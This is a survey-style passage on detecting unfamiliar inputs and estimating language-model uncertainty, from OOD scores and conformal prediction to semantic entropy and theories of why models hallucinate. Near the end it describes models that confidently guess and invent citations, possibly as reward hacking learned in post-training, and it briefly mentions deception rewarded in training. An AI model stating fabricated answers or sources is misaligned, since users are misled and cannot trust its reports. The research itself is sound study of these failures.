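An object detector in a car draws boxes around the things it finds and labels each one. It can miss an unknown object or give it a familiar label. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija et al., 2020) found that detectors often labelled unknown objects as known ones with very high confidence, even though they had been trained to reject anything outside the known classes. An OOD score for each box may catch such mistakes, but it cannot help if the detector draws no box.

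Malinin and colleagues' *Shifts* benchmark covers weather records, translations and driving. The driving task is to predict how nearby vehicles will move, including in cities and weather conditions absent from the training data. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (Lakara, Seth and colleagues, 2021) uses the weather task, in which models predict temperature.

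One study compared a single decision-tree model with an ensemble of ten. For groups of predictions with similar stated uncertainty, it divided the gap between actual and predicted error by the predicted error. The average was 3.55 for the single model and 1.08 for the ensemble. An average above 1 means that some groups had errors more than twice as large as predicted, so even the ensemble was badly overconfident for those groups. These models are not neural networks, but the result fits the 2019 pattern, in which ensembles helped but did not solve the problem.

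Manufacturing offers more controlled conditions. In *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels*, Sergin, Huang and colleagues (2024) used 3,732 image patches that a camera system in a hot steel rolling mill had marked as possible defects. They left one type of defect out of training at a time and tested whether the network recognised it as new. MSP's AUROC was above 0.9 for one defect, about 0.8 for two others and about 0.7 for a fourth, which had only 18 examples.

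Engineers had arranged the defects in a tree, with black and white forms of "overfill" on the same branch, for example. Sergin and colleagues used this to train the network to give some probability to close relatives of the correct type. They then scored each image by

$$s(x) = -\sum_k l_k(\hat{y}) \log f_k(x)$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the predicted probability of type $k$, and $l_k(\hat{y})$ is the share it should get if the predicted type $\hat{y}$ is correct. A new defect tends to spread its remaining probability over unrelated types, which raises the score. The median AUROC improved for all four defects. The test was offline and sorted new defects from known ones, an easier setting than a live production line where most of the steel is sound.

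### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's output into a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The user computes a score for each of $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training, for instance $1 - p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the true label. Let $q$ be the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, when the scores are in ascending order. The set for a new input contains every label whose score is at most $q$, and

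$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With 999 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, $q$ is the 950th score, and the set contains the true label at least 95% of the time. This holds for any classifier, however badly calibrated. A system could accept a set with a single label and pass larger sets to a person.

The 95% guarantee is an average over all patients, so coverage can be 97% for the nine tenths with common conditions and only 77% for the rest. It also requires the new input and the labelled examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all come independently from one distribution. If a new scanner blurs the images, true labels get higher scores and more of them exceed $q$, so coverage can fall below 95% without any sign in the output. Under semantic shift, coverage is zero because the true label is not on the list, and the set for a bicycle may still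 contain only "car".

Ryan Tibshirani and three co-authors (2019) showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* how to restore conformal prediction's coverage guarantee by giving more weight to examples that resemble the new inputs. The user must know how much more or less common each kind of input has become, and the relation between inputs and labels must stay the same. The method therefore suits a known change in the mix of patients better than an undetected fault.

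### What regulators ask for

The European aviation regulator, EASA, comes closest to requiring an OOD monitor. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) asks developers to monitor whether inputs stay within the range and distribution for which they have established performance, and to alert users when inputs fall outside them. The paper is guidance for applicants and is not legally binding.

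Other documents are more general. The European Union's AI Act (2024) will require high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and to let the people overseeing them notice anomalies and intervene. *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), from the American, Canadian and British medical regulators, calls for monitoring how models perform in use. ISO 21448 (2022), a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a component failing, such as when a camera system misreads a scene, and includes monitoring after sale.

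None of these documents sets a minimum detection rate for unfamiliar inputs or a maximum false-alarm rate. The German screening study comes closest to a record of use in the field, and it supports deferring unclear examinations to radiologists. But it does not report how often unfamiliar inputs arrived or how many the software caught, and a regulator would need that evidence to set such limits.

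## Estimating what a language model does not know, 2020 to 2026

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, rather than choosing from a short list of labels like networks that read scans or inspect steel. At each step, a softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. Each step is an ordinary classification, so calibration and entropy apply to it unchanged, but they are harder to apply to a whole answer.

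### What changes when the output is text

Developers train language models on vast collections of text and often do not disclose what is in them, so a user can rarely tell whether a question is in-distribution. The main exception is questions about events that happened after a model's training ended, because the model cannot have read about them. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, test with such questions because wrong answers to them are mostly inventions rather than errors copied from the training text.

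The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. This number mixes doubt about the facts with freedom of wording. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France might write "Paris" half the time and use longer sentences otherwise, so no single wording would get more than 50%. Length matters too, because 20 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 0.12. A common correction averages the log-probability over the tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it but concede that it has little theoretical justification.

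The question also changes from whether an input is familiar to whether a claim is true. A fluent but false or unsupported claim is usually called a "hallucination", a term that covers several different failures. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, separate claims that a supplied document does not support from claims that contradict what the model should have learned in training. By the first standard, a true statement is a hallucination if the document does not support it.

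Farquhar and colleagues focus on wrong answers that change with the random seed, which they call confabulations. A model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name the right variant on one run and a closely related wrong one on the next. A model that has learned a common misconception will instead give the same wrong answer every time.

### Calibration before and after post-training

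Early evidence was encouraging. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) fine-tuned the pretrained models BERT and RoBERTa for three tasks, including paraphrase detection. Both models were well calibrated on familiar kinds of text, and on harder text from other sources their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of the baselines.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested generative language models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Each option had a letter, so a model could answer with a single token, and its probability was not split among different wordings of the same answer. The largest models were well calibrated in this format, and calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt.

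When the team replaced the last answer option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. "None of the above" corresponds to the unknown class in image recognition. To choose it correctly, a model has to evaluate and reject each listed answer individually, not just compare the answers with one another.

In *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a set of multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right, but calibration was significantly worse after post-training. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on questions from the American medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave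 an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

Kadavath and colleagues found that post-training had worsened calibration in their own models. They attributed this to reinforcement learning, which concentrates probability on the responses that earn the most reward. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired calibration on three tests, but they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could correct.

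Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the study of calibration to free-form answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%, and a calibrated model should be right on about 70% of the questions with that confidence.

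Pretraining does not aim for this kind of calibration, but Nakkiran and colleagues explain why it could arise as a by-product. Take a group of questions on which a model is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of its favourite answer by 0.64, and then rescaling so that the total is 1, lowers the confidence to 60%. It also lowers the average loss by 0.023 per question:

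$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. It then assumes, with partial proofs, that pretraining finds every adjustment that is easy to learn. This adjustment is easy to learn only if the network can predict, before it writes the first token, what share of its answers will have each meaning.

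The theory therefore predicts good calibration from pretrained models that answer directly. It does not predict this after reinforcement learning, which optimises something else, or when a model reasons step by step and its final answer is not settled until the end. More than 650 evaluations on trivia, factual questions and mathematics supported this. Nearly all the pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters, while many post-trained models were overconfident. Of three versions of Mistral-7B, the one trained with Direct Preference Optimization, which teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair, was badly miscalibrated. The version fine-tuned only on example answers, with the same kind of loss as in pretraining, was better calibrated.

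Step-by-step reasoning on mathematics made the pretrained models underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the samples.

The good calibration of pretrained models is of limited help to users, who mostly use assistants that have been through post-training, many of which reason before they answer. The theory also covers only questions like those in the training data, so it gives no reason to expect calibration on unfamiliar ones. Similarly, a temperature fitted on clean photographs does not guarantee calibration on blurred ones.

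### Asking the model about its own answers

Kadavath and colleagues also measured a model's confidence without giving it a list of options. They let the model answer freely, then asked it whether that answer was true or false. They used the probability it assigned to "true", which they call P(True), as the confidence score. P(True) stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples. With 20 examples, it became reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general.

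The model also judged an answer better when it was first shown several of its own sampled answers, though this helped less with code and long mathematical solutions than with short answers. Models of every size were better at sorting smaller models' answers into right and wrong than larger models' answers, which suggests that a more capable model's mistakes are harder to recognise, even for that model.

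Another score, P(IK), short for "I know", uses only the question to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. For each trivia question, the team sampled 30 answers and trained the model, through an extra output, to predict the share that were right. The table shows how well P(IK) separated questions the 52-billion-parameter model could answer from those it could not. The broader training covered the first four tasks but not the school mathematics problems.

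| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86.4% | 87.3% |
| Arithmetic | 92.8% | 98.7% |
| Story completion | 60.6% | 85.3% |
| Writing Python functions | 68.7% | 88.1% |
| School mathematics problems | 62.4% | 75.2% |

The model's training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but hardly at all to story completion, where its scores were uniformly low. Their Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Broader training improved the ranking of the mathematics problems, but the scores went from mostly too low to too high.

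P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for any model rather than what this particular model has learned. To check, the team compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's, so the score contains some information about the individual model.

Later tests of self-evaluation were less favourable. Agnimo and colleagues compared P(True) with other methods on three small open models from 2023. When the models had to stay faithful to a supplied document, two versions of P(True) detected unfaithful answers with AUROCs of 63% and 67% on one model and were uninformative on the other two.

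### Confidence stated in words

A user who cannot see a model's probabilities can ask how sure it is. In 2022 Stephanie Lin and two co-authors trained a language model to state in words how confident it was on arithmetic problems. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tried training a model to answer with a percentage, but early experiments did not show the large gains they had hoped for on new tasks, so they used a numerical output instead.

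*Just Ask for Calibration* (Katherine Tian and colleagues, 2023) reported that the confidence percentages written by post-trained models, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, were usually better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Miao Xiong and colleagues, 2024) qualified this, finding that models tended to be overconfident when they stated their confidence, possibly because they imitate the way people express it. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2024 paper as evidence that language models are overconfident.

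The two findings are compatible because post-training makes the model's probabilities less reliable, so a percentage the model states can be more accurate than those probabilities and still be too high. The model generates that percentage as text, and nothing in ordinary training ties it to how often the model is right.

### Semantic entropy

In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal (who had helped to develop Monte Carlo dropout) and Sebastian Farquhar proposed asking a model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers vary in meaning, rather than asking it for a judgement. Farquhar and colleagues published a larger test of the method in *Nature* the following year.

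The method begins by sampling, usually ten answers at temperature 1. It then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, that is, if the truth of either guarantees the truth of the other. The question counts as context, so the single word "Paris" can entail "The capital of France is Paris". A second language model judges entailment, and the method compares each new answer with one member of every existing group. The probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in its group, and semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings:

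$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \log_2 P(c \mid x)$$

The sum includes only the sampled meanings, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can replace $P(c \mid x)$, and this simpler version performed about as well.

An invented example shows the calculation. A model answers ten times when asked for the capital of Australia, each time in different words.

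| Meaning | Answers | Share $p$ | $-p \log_2 p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, about 1.30 bits. Treating every wording as a separate answer would give $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. If all ten sentences named Canberra, the semantic entropy would be zero, but the entropy over wordings would still be 3.32 bits.

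The grouping can go wrong when answers differ in detail. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and another gave only the year. The date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and reported uncertainty although the answers agreed.

### The Nature study and its blind spot

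The main experiment tested six open models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, on 400 questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and simple mathematics. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the reference passages that come with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes with them. They treated one further answer, sampled at a low temperature, as the model's actual answer, and each method predicted whether that answer was wrong.

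| Method | Mean AUROC over 30 combinations |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 79.0% |
| P(True) | 69.8% |
| Entropy of token sequences | 69.1% |
| Classifier trained on internal states | 68.7% |

Semantic entropy scored between 78% and 81% for every model family and size tested. P(True) improved with model size, and the team expected it to become more competitive on very capable models.

Because longer texts contain many claims, the team scored each claim separately. GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 people who were notable but not widely covered online, and the team extracted 150 factual claims from the biographies. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The score was the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim, averaged over the questions. It detected false claims better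 than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. However, when a system discarded more than the most doubtful 20% of claims, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate if it used P(True).

The method cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently. If all ten answers had named Sydney, the semantic entropy would have been zero, the same as for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues state this limit and exclude errors learned from false training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and deception rewarded in training.

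The researchers argue that confabulations must still be a large share of all errors, because semantic entropy predicted errors in general better than methods that can also detect other kinds. That inference depends on the questions and models. The researchers had made the questions harder by removing the passages, which encourages guessing. If a model guessed less, a larger share of its errors would be consistent.

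### Separating ignorance from open questions

Semantic entropy also rises when a question has several good answers. For example, a model asked to name a city in France may vary its reply without lacking any knowledge. That variation reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which Farquhar and colleagues do not separate from epistemic uncertainty. Earlier work on image networks usually separated the two by comparing several plausible models, but few people can afford to train a large language model several times.

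In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024), Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and three co-authors estimate epistemic uncertainty from how much a model's answer depends on its earlier answers. Their method asks a question, adds the model's answer to the prompt as one possible answer, and asks again. If the question is to name a city in France, and the model has learned that Lyon and Marseille are both correct, seeing Lyon in the prompt should not make it much more likely to answer Lyon. If the model is guessing at a single fact it does not know, seeing its earlier guess tends to make it more likely to repeat that guess. The mutual information between successive answers measures this dependence and gives a lower bound on the epistemic uncertainty.

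If a model answers a question with A and B equally often, and still does so after seeing either answer in the prompt, the mutual information is zero. If it instead repeats the answer it has just seen 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Abbasi-Yadkori and co-authors reported that the method detects hallucinations even among questions with several correct answers, where a threshold on the answer's probability fails. The method assumes that correct answers would not depend on one another, so a model that tends to agree with whatever the prompt contains could appear more ignorant than it is.

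Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, return to comparing models but use small ones. Some systems already run a small "draft" model that proposes the next few tokens, which the large model then checks, because this speeds up generation. Park and colleagues use several drafts as a stand-in for an ensemble of large models. If $q_1, \dots, q_K$ are the drafts' predictions for the next token, $\bar{q}$ their average, and $p_T$ the average prediction of the plausible large models, their estimate is

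$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \mathrm{KL}(q_k \,\|\, p_T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \mathrm{KL}(q_k \,\|\, \bar{q}) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar{q} \,\|\, p_T)$$

The first term on the right is the same measure of disagreement used for ensembles, applied to the drafts. The second corrects for the difference between the drafts and the large model. Since nobody can compute $p_T$ exactly, the team trains another small model to imitate it. The team also trains each draft on a separate part of the data to keep the drafts from becoming too alike.

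Suppose two small draft models give a token probabilities of 80% and 40%, and both put the rest on the same alternative. Their disagreement is 0.12 bits. If the large models' average is 60%, which is also the drafts' average, the second term is zero. If it is 90%, the second term adds 0.45 bits, although this gap may only mean that the small models have learned less than the large ones.

On school mathematics problems, the method reduced the error in estimating epistemic uncertainty by up to 37% compared with the baselines. The team simulated the "true" uncertainty in this test by adding random noise to the weights of one eight-billion-parameter model. Noisy copies of one network will share most of its mistakes, as fine-tuned copies of one reward model do, so a close match to their disagreement gives little information about the errors they have in common. The paper also reports that the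 method detects hallucinations about as well as one that repeatedly perturbs the large model, with far less computation.

### Signals inside the network

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues describe a small model that answered a mathematics question wrongly but consistently. Its semantic uncertainty was therefore low, but its internal state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This single example suggests that some consistent errors may leave traces in a model's internal state that are absent from its text.

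Fonseca and colleagues look for such traces in mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for every token. The router gives each expert $i$ a weight $g_i$. With four experts, weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.24 bits, and equal weights have an entropy of 2 bits. High entropy means that no expert clearly suits the token, which may be a sign of unfamiliar material. A second signal compares the outputs $e_i$ of the selected experts:

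$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} g_i\, g_j \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

A low value means the experts produce dissimilar outputs. The analogy with an ensemble is loose, since each ensemble member learns the whole task, while experts train together and may differ because they have specialised.

The detector, InnerExpert, combines these signals with scores from the model's attention and hidden states and passes them to a small trained classifier. Another language model, rather than a person, labels the training answers by comparing them with reference evidence. InnerExpert needs only the single pass that produces the answer, and it scores each token, so it can mark the doubtful part of a sentence. Across five datasets and two models, its AUROC reached 91% for whole answers and 76% for single tokens. These figures do not measure the value of the expert signals alone, since the classifier also uses the attention and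 hidden-state scores. Fonseca and colleagues add that the detector, like sampling methods, assigns low uncertainty to false claims that the model learned from its training text.

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, uses attention alone. At each step, an attention head distributes weights $P$ over the $T$ tokens written so far, according to how much each should influence the next one. The method measures how far these weights are from being equal:

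$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = \log T - H(P)$$

The idea is that attention concentrates on a few informative words when the model has reliable knowledge and spreads out when it does not. A linear classifier trained on answers marked right or wrong learns how much weight to give each attention head.

On three models with three to seven billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was 84% to 85% on trivia and 78% to 80% on questions that require combining several facts. On school mathematics it ranged from 77% to 95%, depending on the model. Removing the 50 heads with the largest weights and retraining did not reduce the AUROC on trivia, so the signal does not come from just a few heads. For one model on the multi-fact questions, van Dijk compares the probe's 78% with 70% for semantic entropy, but the 70% comes from another team's experiment.

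### Whether probes and rankings carry over

Van Dijk trained and tested on different questions from the same dataset. A probe can do well this way by learning what marks an error in one kind of question, and van Dijk notes that probes of hidden states often fail to generalise across tasks for this reason. The same problem appeared in 2022, when P(IK) trained on trivia scored close to chance on story completion. The classifier in the *Nature* study also did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. A probe fitted to labelled errors therefore has the same weakness as an image detector trained on one set of outliers.

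Methods that need no labelled errors avoid this weakness, but choosing among them raises a similar problem because their performance depends on the task. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 estimators on four tasks: staying faithful to a document, answering short factual questions, writing long factual answers, and declining to answer questions about things that do not exist. Most estimators separated right answers from wrong ones moderately or well on short questions, but most were close to guessing on faithfulness to a document.

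To see whether a good estimator on one task is also good on another, the team ranked all the estimators on each task and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. This is the share of estimator pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

| What changes | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| The task, with the same model | 0.09 to 0.13 |
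| The model, on long factual answers | 0.71 |
| The model, on short factual questions | 0.66 |
| The model, on faithfulness to a document | 0.34 |
| The model, on things that do not exist | 0.30 |

A value of 0.1 means that about 55% of pairs keep their order, compared with 50% by chance. An estimator's success on trivia is therefore a very poor predictor of its rank on document summaries.

Some of the estimators' apparent success came from answer length, a much simpler cue. For Llama-2 13B, length detected unfaithful summaries and answers better than any of the estimators, with an AUROC of 75%. Longer answers contain more claims that can go wrong, and the share with at least one unsupported claim rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest fifth. Length was almost useless for detecting unfaithfulness among answers of similar length.

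The methods closest to classical OOD detection did worst. The Mahalanobis distance between an answer's internal representation and those of reference data was among the bottom five estimators in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because a hallucinated answer still comes from the model's own distribution, so it need not look unusual. Detecting unfamiliar material is therefore an even less reliable way to detect errors in language models than it was in image classifiers.

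The plain probability of the answer was one of the strongest scores on average. Two methods that use token probabilities in more elaborate ways ranked answers in much the same order, with correlations of at least 0.78, so they added less than one might expect from their extra computation. A method that checks sampled answers for contradictions was among the seven scores with the highest average, but semantic entropy, a related method, was not.

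This does not directly contradict the *Nature* study, where semantic entropy clearly beat an entropy based on token probabilities. That entropy was averaged over many sampled answers and corrected for length, whereas the plain probability is computed only for the answer the user sees. The tasks and the definition of an error also differed. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues point out that papers in this field often use different rules for judging an answer correct, such as matching the exact words or matching the meaning, and then compare the resulting figures as if they measured the same thing.

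Agnimo and colleagues used older and smaller models because human annotators had already marked the unsupported passages in those models' answers, and they call for tests on larger and more recent ones. They advise validating an estimator on the task it will be used for. This requires answers from that task already marked as right or wrong, although uncertainty estimates were meant to remove the need for such labels.

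## Why language models answer when they do not know

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model answered every time, even though the disagreement between its answers was a usable sign of uncertainty that semantic entropy would probably have detected.

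A model can have an uncertainty signal without acting on it. A developer can block doubtful answers with a separate detector or train the model to write "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that training so often produces models that guess because pretraining makes some errors unavoidable and the usual tests then reward guessing. A version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to the website Live in the Future.

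### Generating is at least as hard as checking

A model that writes only true statements has to give false ones almost no probability, so its probabilities could also be used to tell true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a test called Is-It-Valid. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. Half the test items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution $p$, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. A language model $\hat{p}$ takes the test by accepting a statement $x$ if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and rejecting it otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items it misclassifies, and $\text{err}$ is the probability that it generates an error, then

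$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$$

where $A$ is the set of statements the model accepts. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration at this one threshold.

In the proof, each accepted error has a weight of $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ in the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. If the valid statements that the model rejects make up a share $m$ of the training distribution, they add $m/2$ to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. The model must give rejected statements a total probability of at least $m - \delta$. Each valid one has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of this total, and the rest falls on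 errors.

With prompts, the middle term is the ratio of valid to wrong responses for each question. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the term is about 0.5%. If $\delta$ is 1% and the model misclassifies 20% of the test items, it will state wrong birthdays at least 38% of the time.

### Facts that appear once

A model cannot infer a person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so it must have read it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 training sentences about birthdays are about people who appear only once in the data. Alan Turing showed that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. About 20% of further sentences would then be about people missing from the training data. A calibrated model would give about 20% of its probability to such sentences, but it could only guess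 the dates.

Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for questions whose answers are random and independent of one another. Let $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate, be the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears exactly once with an actual answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{E} - r(N), \qquad r(N) = \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

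where $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and $r(N)$ is an allowance for chance that shrinks as the training set grows. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate is about 18% with 100 million examples and 8% with one million. With 10,000 examples $r(N)$ alone is 0.9, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The theorem also assumes error-free training data, a single way of writing each fact, and test questions from the same distribution as the training questions. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail, and they list OOD questions as an additional source of error. Some errors have a different cause and remedy. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one.

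### Objections to the theory

The bound applies only to a model with a small $\delta$. Pretraining tends to produce a small $\delta$ because otherwise simply rescaling the probabilities would lower the training loss, which is much the same reason Nakkiran and colleagues give for calibration. Post-training need not keep $\delta$ small. A system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise writes "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is a very poor model of its training text. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the paper, OpenAI therefore denies that hallucinations are inevitable, since models can abstain, but accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%.

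Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of the bound by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They used facts about films to train simple models that predict each item from the one before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which the bound allows for, so the share of facts seen once does not predict the hallucination rate by itself.

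They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which concentrates probability on facts the model has learned well. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was significant in six of the eight configurations they tested. The result supports the theory's claim that there is a trade-off between calibration and avoiding hallucination, but it does not show that the models learned to recognise questions they could not answer.

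*Innovation* (2026) raises another objection, that the earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala counts as a fact any statement that the document distribution can contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper instead divides statements into valid ones and errors, but it still assumes that this division is given and that the training data contain only valid statements.

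Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole account. They argue that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, continues patterns in text without access to the world, so it cannot detect when it lacks a fact, regardless of incentives. In their experiments, false answers disappeared only when an external system checked each claim against a structured database and blocked any that failed.

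Their argument is strongest for facts that the training text gets wrong, because the model may contain no signal that they are false. But they are wrong to claim that a model cannot withhold an answer, since "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens like any other. Even if such abstention is only another learned pattern, as they reply, it is useful if it appears more often when the model would otherwise be wrong. The work on P(IK) and internal probes shows that models contain information about when they would be wrong. The external checker is also similar to the database system that Kalai and colleagues describe, and both abstain on everything they do not cover.

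### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Post-training could teach models to abstain, so the theory of pretraining doesn't explain why they still guess afterwards. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing to the benchmarks developers use to compare models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for abstaining, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

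Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is right and $k$ the penalty for a wrong one. Answering has an expected score of $p - k(1-p)$, and abstaining scores 0, so answering pays if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident. In the following invented example, two models each know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40, and the second guesses and gets 10 right.

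| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score without penalty | Score with penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold $t$ to the instructions of existing benchmarks, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for wrong answers. (For a threshold of 75%, the preprint lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) They prefer this to new hallucination tests, which would be outnumbered by tests that reward guessing. Stating the threshold also lets one model do well at every setting by answering more freely when the penalty is low.

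A penalty for wrong answers changes how confident a model should be before answering, but it doesn't make the model's confidence accurate. A model that is 90% confident and right 60% of the time would keep answering under a penalty of 3, for an average score of −0.6. Since post-training often makes models overconfident, new grading rules may achieve little at first unless training also improves the confidence estimates.

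### Whether incentives cause the errors

The grading argument shows what the best test-taker would do, but it doesn't show that the tests made models behave this way. Naboulsi (2026) looked for evidence in invented citations, using open models at several stages of training, in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* If human raters or reward models don't check sources and prefer answers that look well sourced, post-training could teach a model to invent citations.

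The study registered its predictions in advance and used 900 questions on American case law, scientific literature and medicine. Some had well-known sources, some had real but obscure ones, and some had no correct source. A model is unlikely to recall a source for questions in either of the last two groups. If models fabricated sources only because they could not recall real ones, they should do so about equally often in both groups, whereas an incentive to fabricate might produce a difference.

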